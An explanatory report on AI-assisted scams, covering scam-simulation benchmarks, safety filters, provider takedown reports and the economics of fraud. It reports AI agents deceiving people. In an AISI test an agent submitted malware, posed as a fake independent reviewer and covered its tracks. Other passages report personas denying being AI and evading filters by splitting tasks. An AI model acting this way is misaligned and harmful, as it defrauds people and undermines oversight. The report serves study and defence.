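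MakeMePay, an older OpenAI test, has one model openly play a con artist and another play a "mark" who has just received $100. The con artist tries to talk the mark into handing over some of the money. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports 1,000 conversations for each con artist, with GPT-4o always as the mark. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of its conversations, mostly by asking for two or three dollars. OpenAI's deep research model took more money overall, 21% of the total available.

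OpenAI designed MakeMePay to measure ability, but a model's willingness also affects its score. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* reports that o1 got a payment about 25% of the time before OpenAI added safety measures and about 11% afterwards. When Dementaviciute and colleagues ran a version of the test in 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B refused in nearly every conversation. Across the fifteen models they tested, scores had almost no correlation with general ability (−0.04).

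Scams succeeded far less often in the largest simulation than in Squire's. For *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 18,648 dialogues in English and Chinese, covering ten types of fraud. They paired eight models in every combination of scammer and victim and stopped each dialogue after ten turns. The scammer reached its goal in 4.1% to 5.4% of dialogues, depending on the language. The victim identified the scam in about a third, and another 30% to 41% ended without a result. Most of the rest broke down because of a model's safety rules. The researchers had already excluded OpenAI's GPT models, which refused at the first turn.

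Differences in the victims' instructions probably explain much of the gap between 5% and 61%. Yuan and colleagues told the victim to act as an ordinary person in a potentially suspicious situation. Squire's buyers wanted free furniture, were willing to pay for delivery and were told not to accuse anyone. The types of fraud also differed. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many people would pay, as both papers warn.

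It is unclear whether models are easier or harder to deceive than people. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play the target in MakeMePay against GPT-4o, and 32.4% of the control group agreed to pay. The researchers compare this with OpenAI's 57% and suggest that tests between models overestimate human susceptibility. But the 57% was GPT-4.5's score, and Schmalbach, in *GPT-4.5*, reports that GPT-4o scored only 1% against a model. By that comparison, people were much easier to persuade. That comparison is also imperfect, because Fan's participants knew that no real money would leave their accounts.

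A simulated victim is more useful for studying the scammer than the victim. Whether a model refuses or makes up a phone number doesn't depend on the victim being human. To compare how well models deceive, researchers must use the same victim for each, as OpenAI did. Each of Squire's sellers faced a copy of itself as the buyer, so a high score could mean that the seller was skilful or that the buyer was gullible.

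### What a provider can see

Companies that host models train them to refuse scam requests. They can also add safety filters, which are separate models or rules that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In addition, they can monitor accounts for suspicious patterns across many conversations and ban customers who break the rules.

Daniel's first email to Marta asks about a delivery, so it would give a model nothing to refuse and a filter nothing to block. Even the message about new bank details looks like one a real supplier might send. Account monitoring has a better chance of catching the scam, because a provider could notice one customer running two hundred personas like Daniel at different companies. The provider would still have to distinguish that customer from a legitimate business that answers hundreds of people through one account. A banned scammer may open another account, and the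 number of bans a provider announces doesn't show how many scammers it missed.

Training doesn't reliably stop a model from posing as a person either. Gressel and colleagues gave the persona instructions from their week-long experiment to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. They asked each model whether it was an AI, using five wordings 20 times each, and all three models denied it every time.

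### Why friendly messages pass the filters

The same team tested three filters that companies offer to developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write 250 romance-baiting conversations, each lasting seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day. These covered first contact and trust-building but not the theft. Three experts on such scams checked 40% of the conversations for realism. For comparison, the researchers also generated 250 conversations of each of three other kinds. The filters examined one message at a time, and a single alert flagged the whole conversation.

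| Conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers read the flagged romance-baiting conversations and judged every alert to be a mistake, so they report a true detection rate of 0.0%. In one conversation, OpenAI's filter had classed a teasing compliment as harassment. The 18.8% flag rate probably reflects the conversations' length, since several hundred messages give many chances for a false alarm.

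Llama Guard's results are the most useful for comparing types of scam. It caught nearly all the tax scams, which use threats and urgency, but none of the romance-baiting, where each message is kind and ordinary. The other two filters missed every kind of scam because their makers designed them mainly to detect abusive language, so their failure is weak evidence about romance-baiting in particular. All three filters are tools for developers, and the test didn't cover providers' internal monitoring.

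Gressel and colleagues recommend examining whole conversations for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. OpenAI notes in its system card that influence operations it has detected often involve repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which supports looking at behaviour over time. But if the senior specialist who handles the Sinker stage writes without AI, the provider may see weeks of affectionate conversation and not the request for money.

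### A gate for manipulative requests

*Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tested a filter built specifically for manipulation in relationships. Half of the benchmark's 110 requests come from people who want to manipulate someone, for example by making a false story more believable. The other half come from people who fear they are being manipulated and want advice, so a filter that blocked the whole subject would deny them help.

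The researchers tested a small open model, Llama 3.2, running as an agent. It gave harmful help with 69% of the manipulative requests, and with 60% when the researchers added a general safety instruction. They then added a gate, in which a second model scores each draft reply for harm and labels any manipulative tactics in it. If a score is too high or a dangerous tactic appears, the gate replaces the reply with a refusal. With the gate, harmful help fell to 0%, and the people asking for protection still got useful advice.

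The same judging model controlled the gate and graded the results, so a score near zero was likely from the start. A second judging model also found no harmful replies, which makes the result more credible. But human reviewers often disagreed about which replies were harmful, and some ambiguous requests still got partial help. In the main test, the researchers also told the gate which requests came from manipulators. Without that information, the gate still let no harmful replies through and wrongly blocked only one request for protection.

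The benchmark covers people who ask for help with manipulation, many of whom state their aim. Such a gate has much less to detect when an agent already has a persona and a friendly conversation to continue. The researchers also tested 40 staged conversations, in which harmful help with manipulative requests fell from 30% to 0%, but these conversations were short compared with weeks of romance-baiting.

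### Models that no provider can withdraw

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, also called weights, so that anyone can download and run the model. Once attackers have a copy, the developer can't monitor their use, close their accounts or take the model back. Attackers can also retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. A gate like Tan's doesn't stop them, because they run the software themselves and can leave the gate out.

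The six open-weight models in Squire's experiment collected payments in 76% of their conversations, compared with 40% for the four closed ones. The groups overlap, though, as GPT collected more often than Muse or Qwen. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a joint test by government AI institutes, gave two unnamed models tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages. The closed model did better here too, behaving safely in about 46% of tasks, compared with about 23% for the open-weight one. The open-weight model was also smaller, which may explain some of the difference. On the fraud tasks alone, the two models together behaved safely about 35% of the time.

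Some people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which could monitor and ban customers even though the models' developers can't. Squire reached all six models this way. Attackers who wanted to avoid this oversight would have to run a model on their own hardware, as in the Braunschweig phishing experiment.

Safeguards on the leading closed models can still make scams less convenient and keep some attackers from using the strongest systems. They also give providers a chance to catch scammers who rely on hosted models, such as the insiders who used ChatGPT. They achieve little against a scam as simple as the furniture one, because Qwen, with only 27 billion parameters, collected payments in 89 of 120 conversations. They may matter more for scams that take weeks. The agent that won volunteers' trust ran on closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Gressel and colleagues didn't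 test whether an open-weight model could do the same.

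## Documented operations and the work still done by people

Squire's sellers took money only from simulated buyers. Evidence on what real scammers automate comes mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish accounts of customers they have caught and banned. Each company can see how people use its own models, but usually not what the same people do with a rival's model or an open-weight model on their own hardware. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, as the most notable and novel it found, and warns that they aren't typical. Such cases show what some operations have automated, but not how common those operations are.

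### A network of dating apps

Anthropic found the most automated conversations in a case it labels GTG-15001. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its term for people who abuse AI.) A studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps, which it aimed at users in the United States and advertised as fully human. Claude also played most of the people on the apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 users in conversations totalling about 2.36 million messages.

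Roughly three in four of the profiles users swiped through were AI personas, and users had no way to tell them from the real people. Matching and messaging used up a quota, and users paid for coins to refill it, so the studio could earn more the longer a persona kept somebody talking. Because the app charged users directly, the personas did not have to invent an investment or a family emergency to get money.

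The personas ran without human direction. Their instructions were to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages, never admit to being automated, and deflect requests for photos or video calls. Other software faked likes and profile visits, played recorded "video" when no real person was free, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

The real people in the feed were gig workers, whom the studio recruited by invitation and paid for each message, video call and social media follow-back. Their main role was to prove that the app had real people on it. A small model from another company suggested three replies at a time, and if the worker tapped one in time, it replaced the reply Claude would otherwise have sent. Anthropic doesn't say how many workers there were, but if the three-to-one ratio held across the whole network, there were about 1,600.

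Dating platforms already paid people for some of this work. ICIJ (2026), an international consortium of investigative journalists, reports that several platforms work with marketing firms that employ "chat operators" to build up the profiles of hired models and translate their love notes in real time. The platforms deny paying models to pose as genuine dates.

The network averaged about 170,000 messages a day, which a human workforce could have matched. The Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped had roughly 260 conversational staff, who could have sent that many if each had typed a message every minute and a half through a sixteen-hour shift. The network talked to about 1,800 new users a day, only slightly more than the 1,700 or so that Koorimannil, the trafficked worker who used AI tools in Myanmar, targeted by himself. The studio's advantage was the attention it gave each target.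 It sent an average of up to 94 messages per user in two weeks, whereas many of Koorimannil's targets may have received only an opening line.

The studio also divided the work between AI companies. Claude handled the conversations, the small model suggested the workers' replies and rated how attractive faces were, and a third model edited the profile pictures. Each provider saw only its own part, and none looked like fraud by itself. Even the conversations resembled those in an ordinary companion app, because they didn't include the false advertising or the charges.

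Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some where users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, its reasoning identified the harm but it carried on, as several of Squire's sellers had. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted the other AI companies. The bans may have had little lasting effect, because the studio had bought most of its access through resellers that rotate accounts.

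When a user matched with a persona, bought coins and never asked for a video call, no worker was involved between the first message and the payment. There were probably a great many such conversations, but the network still relied on workers to reassure doubtful users. Anthropic doesn't report how much users spent, so the case is weak evidence on whether AI personas can extract large sums, which are much harder to get than a few dollars for coins.

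### Two scam operations in Cambodia

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a much less automated scam, Operation "Date Bait", which it traces to Cambodia. It targeted young men in Indonesia with social media adverts for a high-end dating and escort service. The scammers chose the audience using keywords such as "golf" and "yachts", and ChatGPT wrote the text.

The adverts linked to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. It asked what kind of woman and relationship the target wanted, then sent him to Telegram. There, automated replies and human operators using ChatGPT kept flirting with him and invited him to join a fake dating platform. The platform displayed AI-generated announcements congratulating invented members on winning prizes.

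Once the target trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over. Mentors were people who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the target to complete paid "missions", each costing more than the last. The scammers called the final and largest demand the "kill". One letter told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct a made-up data error. That was worth about $1,200, although OpenAI's report converts it to $12,000.

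This division of labour closely resembles the one insiders described to Gressel and colleagues. Software handled most of the Hook stage and part of the Line stage, while people ran the Sinker stage, using AI to help them write. The operation also had separate teams for finding leads, receiving them and supervising staff. It used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to compile daily reports estimating how much each victim could still pay.

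OpenAI estimates that the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures. Scammers may exaggerate to their bosses, and the count leaves out conversations that never passed through OpenAI's models.

A second Cambodian network, probably in or around the border city of Poipet, relied more on people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes staff who used ChatGPT to translate and draft messages, develop personas, and forge passports, legal notices and trading screens. They ran romance, investment and gambling scams and also posed as police officers collecting fines. OpenAI mentions no automated chatbot, so everything it describes fits the drafting level of automation.

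The network's administrative records also suggest that it still needed many workers. Its staff used ChatGPT to write job adverts for "chatters", with flights, meals and visas included. The network would have had little reason to recruit chatters from abroad if it had automated its conversations. Staff also used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations referred to detention and escape attempts.

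A year earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had described the same pattern, concluding that the groups the company banned were adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. Date Bait went slightly further by using a chatbot for the first stage of an otherwise conventional scam. Of the scams described here, only the dating-app network was built around AI from the start.

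### Tools sold to scammers

Many scammers buy their AI from other criminals, or from companies that don't ask what it is for. In 2025 an independent researcher pointed Anthropic to a Telegram bot that sold help with romance scams. Anthropic (2025) reports that the bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, offered several companies' models and advertised Claude as the emotionally intelligent one. A scammer could ask the bot for a compliment to send to a particular target, or for a better profile picture. It supported scams against people in the United States, Japan and Korea.

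The bot only wrote messages. Its users chose whom to contact, sent the texts and asked for the money. The figure of 10,000 is the number of users, some of whom may only have tried the bot, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how many people those users deceived.

Anthropic grouped the bot with three other cases, in which different criminals used AI to profile people from stolen browsing data, run a shop for stolen cards and sell false identities. It called the four cases together an "end-to-end fraud supply chain". The phrase describes a market in which AI helps somebody at every stage, but no single operation in it ran from start to finish without people.

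C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates security threats, provides independent evidence on such tools. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined two sets of software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. The first translated chats in more than 100 languages and included a role-play chatbot running on GPT-4, to which users could add knowledge of a particular industry. The second gathered conversations from 15 messaging platforms on one screen, generated automatic replies and let one scammer pass a victim to another.

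The second set also included a program that monitored staff by taking random screenshots of their desktops, recording their hours and writing reports on their behaviour. Di Girolamo thinks it probably helped bosses check quotas. If so, some of the AI in compounds does a supervisor's job while people still do the typing. Di Girolamo established what the programs could do partly by reading their code, which doesn't show how often scammers switched on the automatic replies. The company behind the second set closed in December 2025, saying that hackers had disabled its systems.

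The Associated Press took part in the investigation and interviewed about three dozen current and former scammers. AP's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) adds satellite evidence that criminals have built at least 25 new compounds deep inside Myanmar since a crackdown near the Thai border in autumn 2025. Some may replace sites the operators lost, but operators would have less reason to build accommodation for workers if they expected software to take over the chatting soon.

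Both AI companies depended on outsiders for some of these cases. The second Cambodian investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, and AP reports that OpenAI banned three accounts after AP journalists shared their findings.

### Phishing by an espionage group

A Russian-speaking espionage group automated phishing more thoroughly than any of these scammers. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and says its own evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a team of Russian state hackers. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers.

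AI gathered public information to build lists of targets. Automated workflows then chose and registered web addresses, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims whose accounts or devices the group had compromised. If security software detected the group's malicious programs, other agents rebuilt them until they were no longer detected. The human operator stepped in mainly to revise the agents' written instructions.

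The espionage group worked in much the same way as Heiding and colleagues' experiment, but it attacked real governments. It relied on phishing to take over cloud email accounts and obtained mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office.

Anthropic notes that in the operations it studied, people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. It doesn't say how many emails were sent, so nobody can compare the success rate with those from Braunschweig or Heiding's experiment. It also describes no long conversations. Phishing needs only one mistake from the target, which makes it easier to automate than a fraud that depends on building trust over weeks.

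### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive real people although nobody had asked it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

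Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort.

According to AISI's technical report, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes at length, that agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found a public project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the challenge. It proposed a change to the project's code that looked like a fix for a crash but contained malicious code. The people who maintain the project would have had to approve the change.

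The agent researched both maintainers and emailed them under invented personas. It also sent files through an online transfer service. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had checked the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of its reasoning, it delayed this comment by a few minutes "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It used the first account to thank the second. The agent also edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

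The attempt failed because people checked the code. A maintainer refused the change, and the member of the public who gave the warning had already become suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. On 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

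The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told them to leave real people alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake can't fully explain the behaviour.

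Outside experts disagreed about how surprising this was. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that the agents were built to find ways to break into systems and did so: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several companies keep using methods their operators did not authorise. Mitchell's point explains the malicious code better than it explains the fake reviewer. Still, AISI can't be sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it thought the maintainers were part of the exercise, it may have considered deceiving them legitimate.

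That uncertainty matters a great deal for judging whether the model would deceive people on its own initiative, but less for fraud, because a fraudster can tell an agent to deceive. In this incident, software chose the target, did the research, invented the identities, made the request and answered objections without a person directing it. This was end-to-end automation by the definition used here, although the person who started the system had a different goal. The agent also picked the wrong project and failed to persuade anyone to accept its code. AISI warns that a few events under unusual conditions can't establish how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

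### The tasks left to people

In these operations, software could already find or screen targets, write to them, maintain a persona and ask for small payments. People still mostly handled the following tasks.

| Task | Who did it | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Appearing live and following users back on social media | The dating apps' gig workers | Doubtful users wanted proof of a real person |
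| Pressing for large payments | Mentors in Date Bait | A mistake could lose the whole sum |
| Setting goals and choosing the kind of target | Scam managers and the espionage group | The choice depends on what the group wants |
| Maintaining the software and access to models | The app studio's staff and the espionage group | Instructions need revising, and providers ban accounts |
| Receiving and moving the money | Probably scam staff and money mules | Banks and payment firms ask who owns an account |

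**Live video** has the clearest technical obstacle to automation. Automated avatars were easy to spot in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, so the dating-app studio had good reason to hire people to appear on camera. In an older case, reported by Anthropic in 2025, North Korean workers were obtaining technical jobs at Western companies under false identities, although they seemed unable to write code or professional English without Claude. AI supplied the skills, but a person still had to appear as the employee. Better avatars would reduce this need for people, and live face swaps already let one worker play many personas.

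**Large payments** may stay with people more for financial reasons than technical ones. Only a small share of conversations in a compound reach this stage, so replacing the specialist who handles it would save little in wages and risk losing the most valuable victims. This may be why Gressel's insiders opposed automating it. Nobody has shown that current models would handle this stage badly, and the dating apps avoided the need for large payments by collecting many small ones.

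**Moving the money** is the task these reports cover least. AI companies see conversations and code, where a transfer between two money mules may leave no trace. None of the cases includes evidence that an agent recruited mules or opened accounts for them, but the companies often couldn't see this if it happened. The dating apps took payments through outside processors, so the studio may not have needed mules.

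The table omits ordinary chatting because people still do much of it, even though software can. The chatters wanted in Poipet would have done much the same work as Claude's personas. Gressel's insiders gave cost as the main reason for still using people. A criminal group that already has a guarded building, trained staff and a working script may also see no need to change.

The tasks in the table need far fewer people than chatting does. A worker who only takes video calls is needed when a target asks for one, and a closer is needed when a target is ready to pay a large sum. An operation organised this way could contact many more people without a proportional increase in staff, as long as most targets never ask for a video call.

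## What an attack costs and who becomes worth attacking

When software replaces the chatters, each conversation costs less, so fraudsters can afford to try people with far less money than Marta. She was worth two weeks of friendly emails because she had £18,400 to send.

### The profit inequality

On average, an attack pays when

success rate × net gain > cost per target

The success rate is the share of people approached who pay. Net gain is what the attacker keeps from each person who pays, after the money mule and any other helpers take their cut. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that an attacker has to average the gain over the failures as well as the successes. The cost also has to include finding the targets and turning whatever they give away into money.

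Suppose that one in ten frauds like the one on Marta works, that the mule keeps 20%, and that two weeks of part-time attention costs the fraudster £500 per target. A successful fraud on an £18,400 invoice leaves the fraudster £14,720 after the mule's cut. That averages £1,472 per target, nearly three times the cost. A £300 invoice brings in an average of only £24, so the fraudster loses £476 per target. The fraudster breaks even on an invoice of £6,250.

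If an agent can run the same fraud for £1, the smallest worthwhile invoice falls to £12.50. An agent that succeeds only once in a hundred attempts would still break even at £125. These invented figures illustrate why a large fall in cost can matter more than a large fall in skill.

### Why scammers want only gullible people to reply

In the best-known model of whom scammers approach, Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, divides a population into viable targets, who will pay if approached, and everyone else. The share of viable targets is d. Each one brings the attacker a net gain of G, and each non-viable person wastes an amount C. Approaching everyone is profitable when the gains exceed the waste:

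d × G > (1 − d) × C, which is the same as d / (1 − d) > C / G

An attacker who gains $2,000 from each viable target and wastes $20 on each of the others breaks even if about 1 person in 100 is viable. If the wasted cost falls to 20 cents, 1 in 10,000 is enough.

A gain of $2,000 is realistic for romance scams. NordVPN's *The cost of heartbreak* (2026), which uses data from the US Federal Trade Commission, gives a median reported loss of about $2,050 for the first three quarters of 2025. The average works out at about $34,000, because a few victims lose very large sums. A scammer's profit depends on the average, so $2,000 is a cautious estimate even after the cost of moving the money.

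An attacker who would lose money by approaching everyone has to choose targets. Herley assumes that the attacker scores people on visible clues, such as where they live and work, and approaches only those above a cut-off. A higher cut-off wastes less effort but misses more of the people who would have paid. In one of Herley's examples, a random person who would pay scores higher than a random person who would not 90% of the time.

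The table applies that score to a million people, of whom 1,000 are viable and worth $2,000 each. The attacker picks the most profitable cut-off in each case.

| | $20 wasted per non-viable person | $0.20 wasted per non-viable person |
|---|---|---|
| People approached | 15,000 | 643,000 |
| Viable people reached, out of 1,000 | 358 | 985 |
| Profit with the best cut-off | $421,000 | $1,842,000 |
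| Result of approaching everyone | Loss of $18 million | Profit of $1,800,000 |

At $20 per conversation, the attacker does not approach nearly two-thirds of the viable targets, because finding them would cost more than they would bring in. At 20 cents, the attacker reaches almost all of them, and using the score to choose targets adds only about $42,000 to the profit from approaching everyone. Many people who would fall for a scam have so far escaped because finding them cost too much, and they lose that protection when conversations cost almost nothing.

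The table assumes that software persuades as many people as a human scammer would. If it persuaded only a tenth as many, its maximum profit would be about $127,000, compared with the human scammer's $421,000, but it would spend about an eighth as much on wasted conversations.

Good scores are also hard to build. If 1 person in 10,000 is viable and an attacker needs to succeed with 1 in 20, Herley calculates that the attacker must find clues 500 times as common among viable people as among the rest. A positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. An attacker who needs to succeed with only 1 in 2,000 can use clues that are just five times as common.

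Attackers also have to find many victims before they can learn which clues matter. Cheap conversations make this much easier too, because an operation can approach people almost at random, record who pays and use the results to choose the next group.

#### The obviously implausible story

Herley's model offers an explanation for why emails about a fortune stuck in Nigeria are so absurd. Sending them costs almost nothing, but somebody has to answer each reply. An absurd story puts off sceptics before they can waste the scammer's time. Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* (2012) quotes Herley's prediction that a less outlandish email would attract more replies, including more viable ones, but earn less.

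An example with invented reply numbers shows how this can happen and how cheap conversation reverses it. The gain is again $2,000 per viable person.

| Opening story | Replies | Viable people among them | Profit at $20 per wasted conversation | Profit at $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 10 | $200 | $19,802 |
| Absurd | 100 | 8 | $14,160 | $15,982 |

When a person has to answer the replies, the absurd story earns about 70 times as much as the plausible one, even though it loses two of the ten victims. The plausible story earns more if software answers the replies. If the model is right, we should expect scammers who automate their conversations to drop the absurd stories, and the public will lose one of the easiest signs of a scam to spot.

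Herley's explanation has never had much evidence behind it. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he had no data on how often different stories succeed, and suggests that unskilled scammers may use whatever story takes the least effort. Unskilled scammers copying an old script would produce the same emails as skilled ones trying to filter who replies. Herley's arithmetic holds either way, and scam compounds certainly do screen people.

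### Targeted attacks and the price of a good email

Herley had earlier used similar reasoning to explain why most people never face a carefully targeted attack. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) separates attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of targets, such as bulk phishing, from attacks that take effort for each person. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they need victims who are worth much more than average and whose value is visible from outside. Wealth and fame suit them well because a small minority holds most of both, which leaves everyone else fairly well protected from targeted attacks.

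Herley's later paper classes spear phishing as an attack that doesn't scale, along with the long conversations that follow a Nigerian scam email. Automation doesn't quite change that. If an agent spends three cents researching and writing to each person, targeting twice as many people still costs twice as much. But three cents is so little that the cost no longer protects ordinary people.

The click-through rates from Braunschweig show when a human writer is still worth paying for. Czybik and colleagues got clicks from 24.2% of recipients with emails personalised by hand and from 10.0% with automated ones. The automated emails cost about three cents each, while a human-written email would cost about $5 if it took seven minutes at $43 an hour.

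The human writer gets 14.2 more clicks per hundred emails but costs $4.97 more per email. Each extra click therefore costs about $35 ($4.97 ÷ 0.142), so the human writer is the better choice only if a click is worth more than that. At $35 a click, both methods earn about $3.47 per recipient.

If each successful fraud brings in $2,000, a click is worth $35 when 1.75% of clicks end in a payment. That rate is well inside the range Heiding and colleagues took from marketing, so either method could be more profitable.

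The $5 wage also makes human labour look expensive. At $2 an hour, seven minutes of work cost about 23 cents, and the human writer becomes more profitable than the AI once a click is worth about $1.40. But a trafficked worker with a script would probably get fewer clicks than the expert in Braunschweig.

This applies to an attacker with a fixed list of targets. When the list is almost unlimited, the cost per click matters more than the number of clicks per recipient. A click costs about 30 cents with automated emails and nearly $21 with a $5 human writer, so an attacker with a limited budget does better by sending automated emails to more people. A well-run gang would do best to let software write to everyone and keep its best people for a few rich targets.

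Software also makes it worthwhile for attackers to personalise emails to people who used to get only bulk mail. In Braunschweig, among recipients with public information available, 5.3% clicked on a generic email and 10% clicked on one personalised by software. The personalised email costs three cents, so the extra 4.7 percentage points cover its cost once a click is worth about 64 cents.

Heiding and colleagues calculate that automation makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable in large campaigns. But the profit being multiplied may be small, since an earlier simulation they cite found phishing so unprofitable that only people with a strong taste for risk would take it up.

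### What an automated romance scam costs

Software has more difficulty undercutting human labour in romance-baiting, because captive workers cost so little. Gressel's insiders thought captive labour was still cheaper than a model, but Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) concluded in *Cheap Date?* that the model was cheaper.

EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) describes an artificial online world that researchers built so AI agents could run a romance scam without meeting any real people. It linked a dating service, a social network and webmail. The researchers gave 19 models ten attempts each. An attempt counted as complete if the agent sent an email that asked for a bank transfer and included payment details. Human reviewers checked the automated scoring.

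Agents completed the scam in 21 of the 190 attempts (11%), all using open models of moderate size. Each model had ten attempts, so at least three different models succeeded. Very small models weren't capable enough to run the scam by themselves, and the closed models from leading companies generally stopped before the request for money.

A completed attempt cost about 20 cents in model use, and the average run cost about 30 cents. Francis and colleagues also drew up a budget for a romance scam and compared the agents with human labour in scam centres. They conclude that a moderately sized open model can cut the cost of a scam by more than 90%.

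That saving depends heavily on the cost of human labour. Suppose a compound spends $20 a day on a worker who chats with 100 people at once and, like Koorimannil in Myanmar, has four days to win each one over. The labour costs 80 cents per target, so a 20-cent agent saves 75%. At $50 a day, the labour costs $2 per target and the agent saves 90%. Captive labour is cheap enough to explain why bosses in 2024 saw no reason to switch to agents, but an operation that pays ordinary wages has far more to gain.

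Real victims would also take more work than the simulated ones, which the researchers had programmed to comply so that they could watch the agents go through every step. Real people hesitate, ask for video calls and disappear for days, and most never pay, but every conversation uses model time. The 20 cents is the cost of a conversation with somebody who agrees to everything, and the cost per real victim would be many times higher. But human scammers also spend most of their time on people who never pay, so a low success rate raises the cost per victim for both humans and AI agents.

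The low completion rate probably understates what a scammer could achieve, because all the models used the same general setup and nobody adjusted the instructions or tools to suit a particular one. A scammer would test several models, keep the best and improve the software around it. If the 30-cent average covers all 190 attempts, the experiment cost about $57, so a scammer could repeat this kind of search for very little money.

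*Cheap Date?* describes the leading models' safeguards as robust against such scams, which is hard to reconcile with Squire's furniture experiment, where GPT and Claude Sonnet usually took the money. The task probably explains much of the difference. A delivery fee is a normal part of selling furniture, while a request for a bank transfer in a new online romance looks like fraud to almost anyone. The researchers also didn't try to get round the safeguards, as a determined scammer would.

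### What stays scarce when conversation is cheap

Cutting the cost of conversation by 90% cuts the total cost of a scam by less, because a scam has other costs. Suppose a gang spends $60 of every $100 on people who chat with victims and $40 on accounts, money mules and software. If AI agents reduce the $60 to $6, the total falls to $46, a saving of 54%. The other costs then make up most of the total, so cheaper models would save little more.

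**Accounts and phone numbers** are the first cost, because an agent can't talk to anybody without a profile, an email address or a number. Platforms ban scammers' accounts, so attackers must keep buying new ones. If an account costs $2 and lasts for 20 conversations, it adds 10 cents to each. If the platform closes it after two, it adds $1 to each, five times the price of a completed run in the simulation. In Herley's model, with a gain of $2,000, that extra dollar raises the share of viable people needed to break even from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,700.

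This supply is also becoming easier to run. Scammers use phone farms, large banks of phones that one operator controls, to make many accounts look like separate people. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from the security company Human Security that AI is sharply lowering the barriers to running one. The operator still has to get hold of the phones and numbers, which software can't create.

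**Cash-out** has long limited online crime. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover fraud, so a thief needs a mule to send the money on irreversibly. Herley argues that a mule is good for only one or two uses before transactions start to bounce. The number of mules, rather than stolen passwords, therefore limits how much password thieves can take. This would also explain reports that stolen bank logins sell for a tiny fraction of the account balance.

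If each mule handled two payments, a gang attacking the million people in the earlier table would need about 180 mules for the 358 victims of the expensive attack and about 490 for the 985 victims of the cheap one. A gang that could find only 100 mules could collect 200 payments either way. Cheaper conversation would not let the gang collect from more victims, but it would let the gang talk to more people and collect from the 200 with the most money. A shortage of mules can therefore change who gets robbed without much reducing the total taken.

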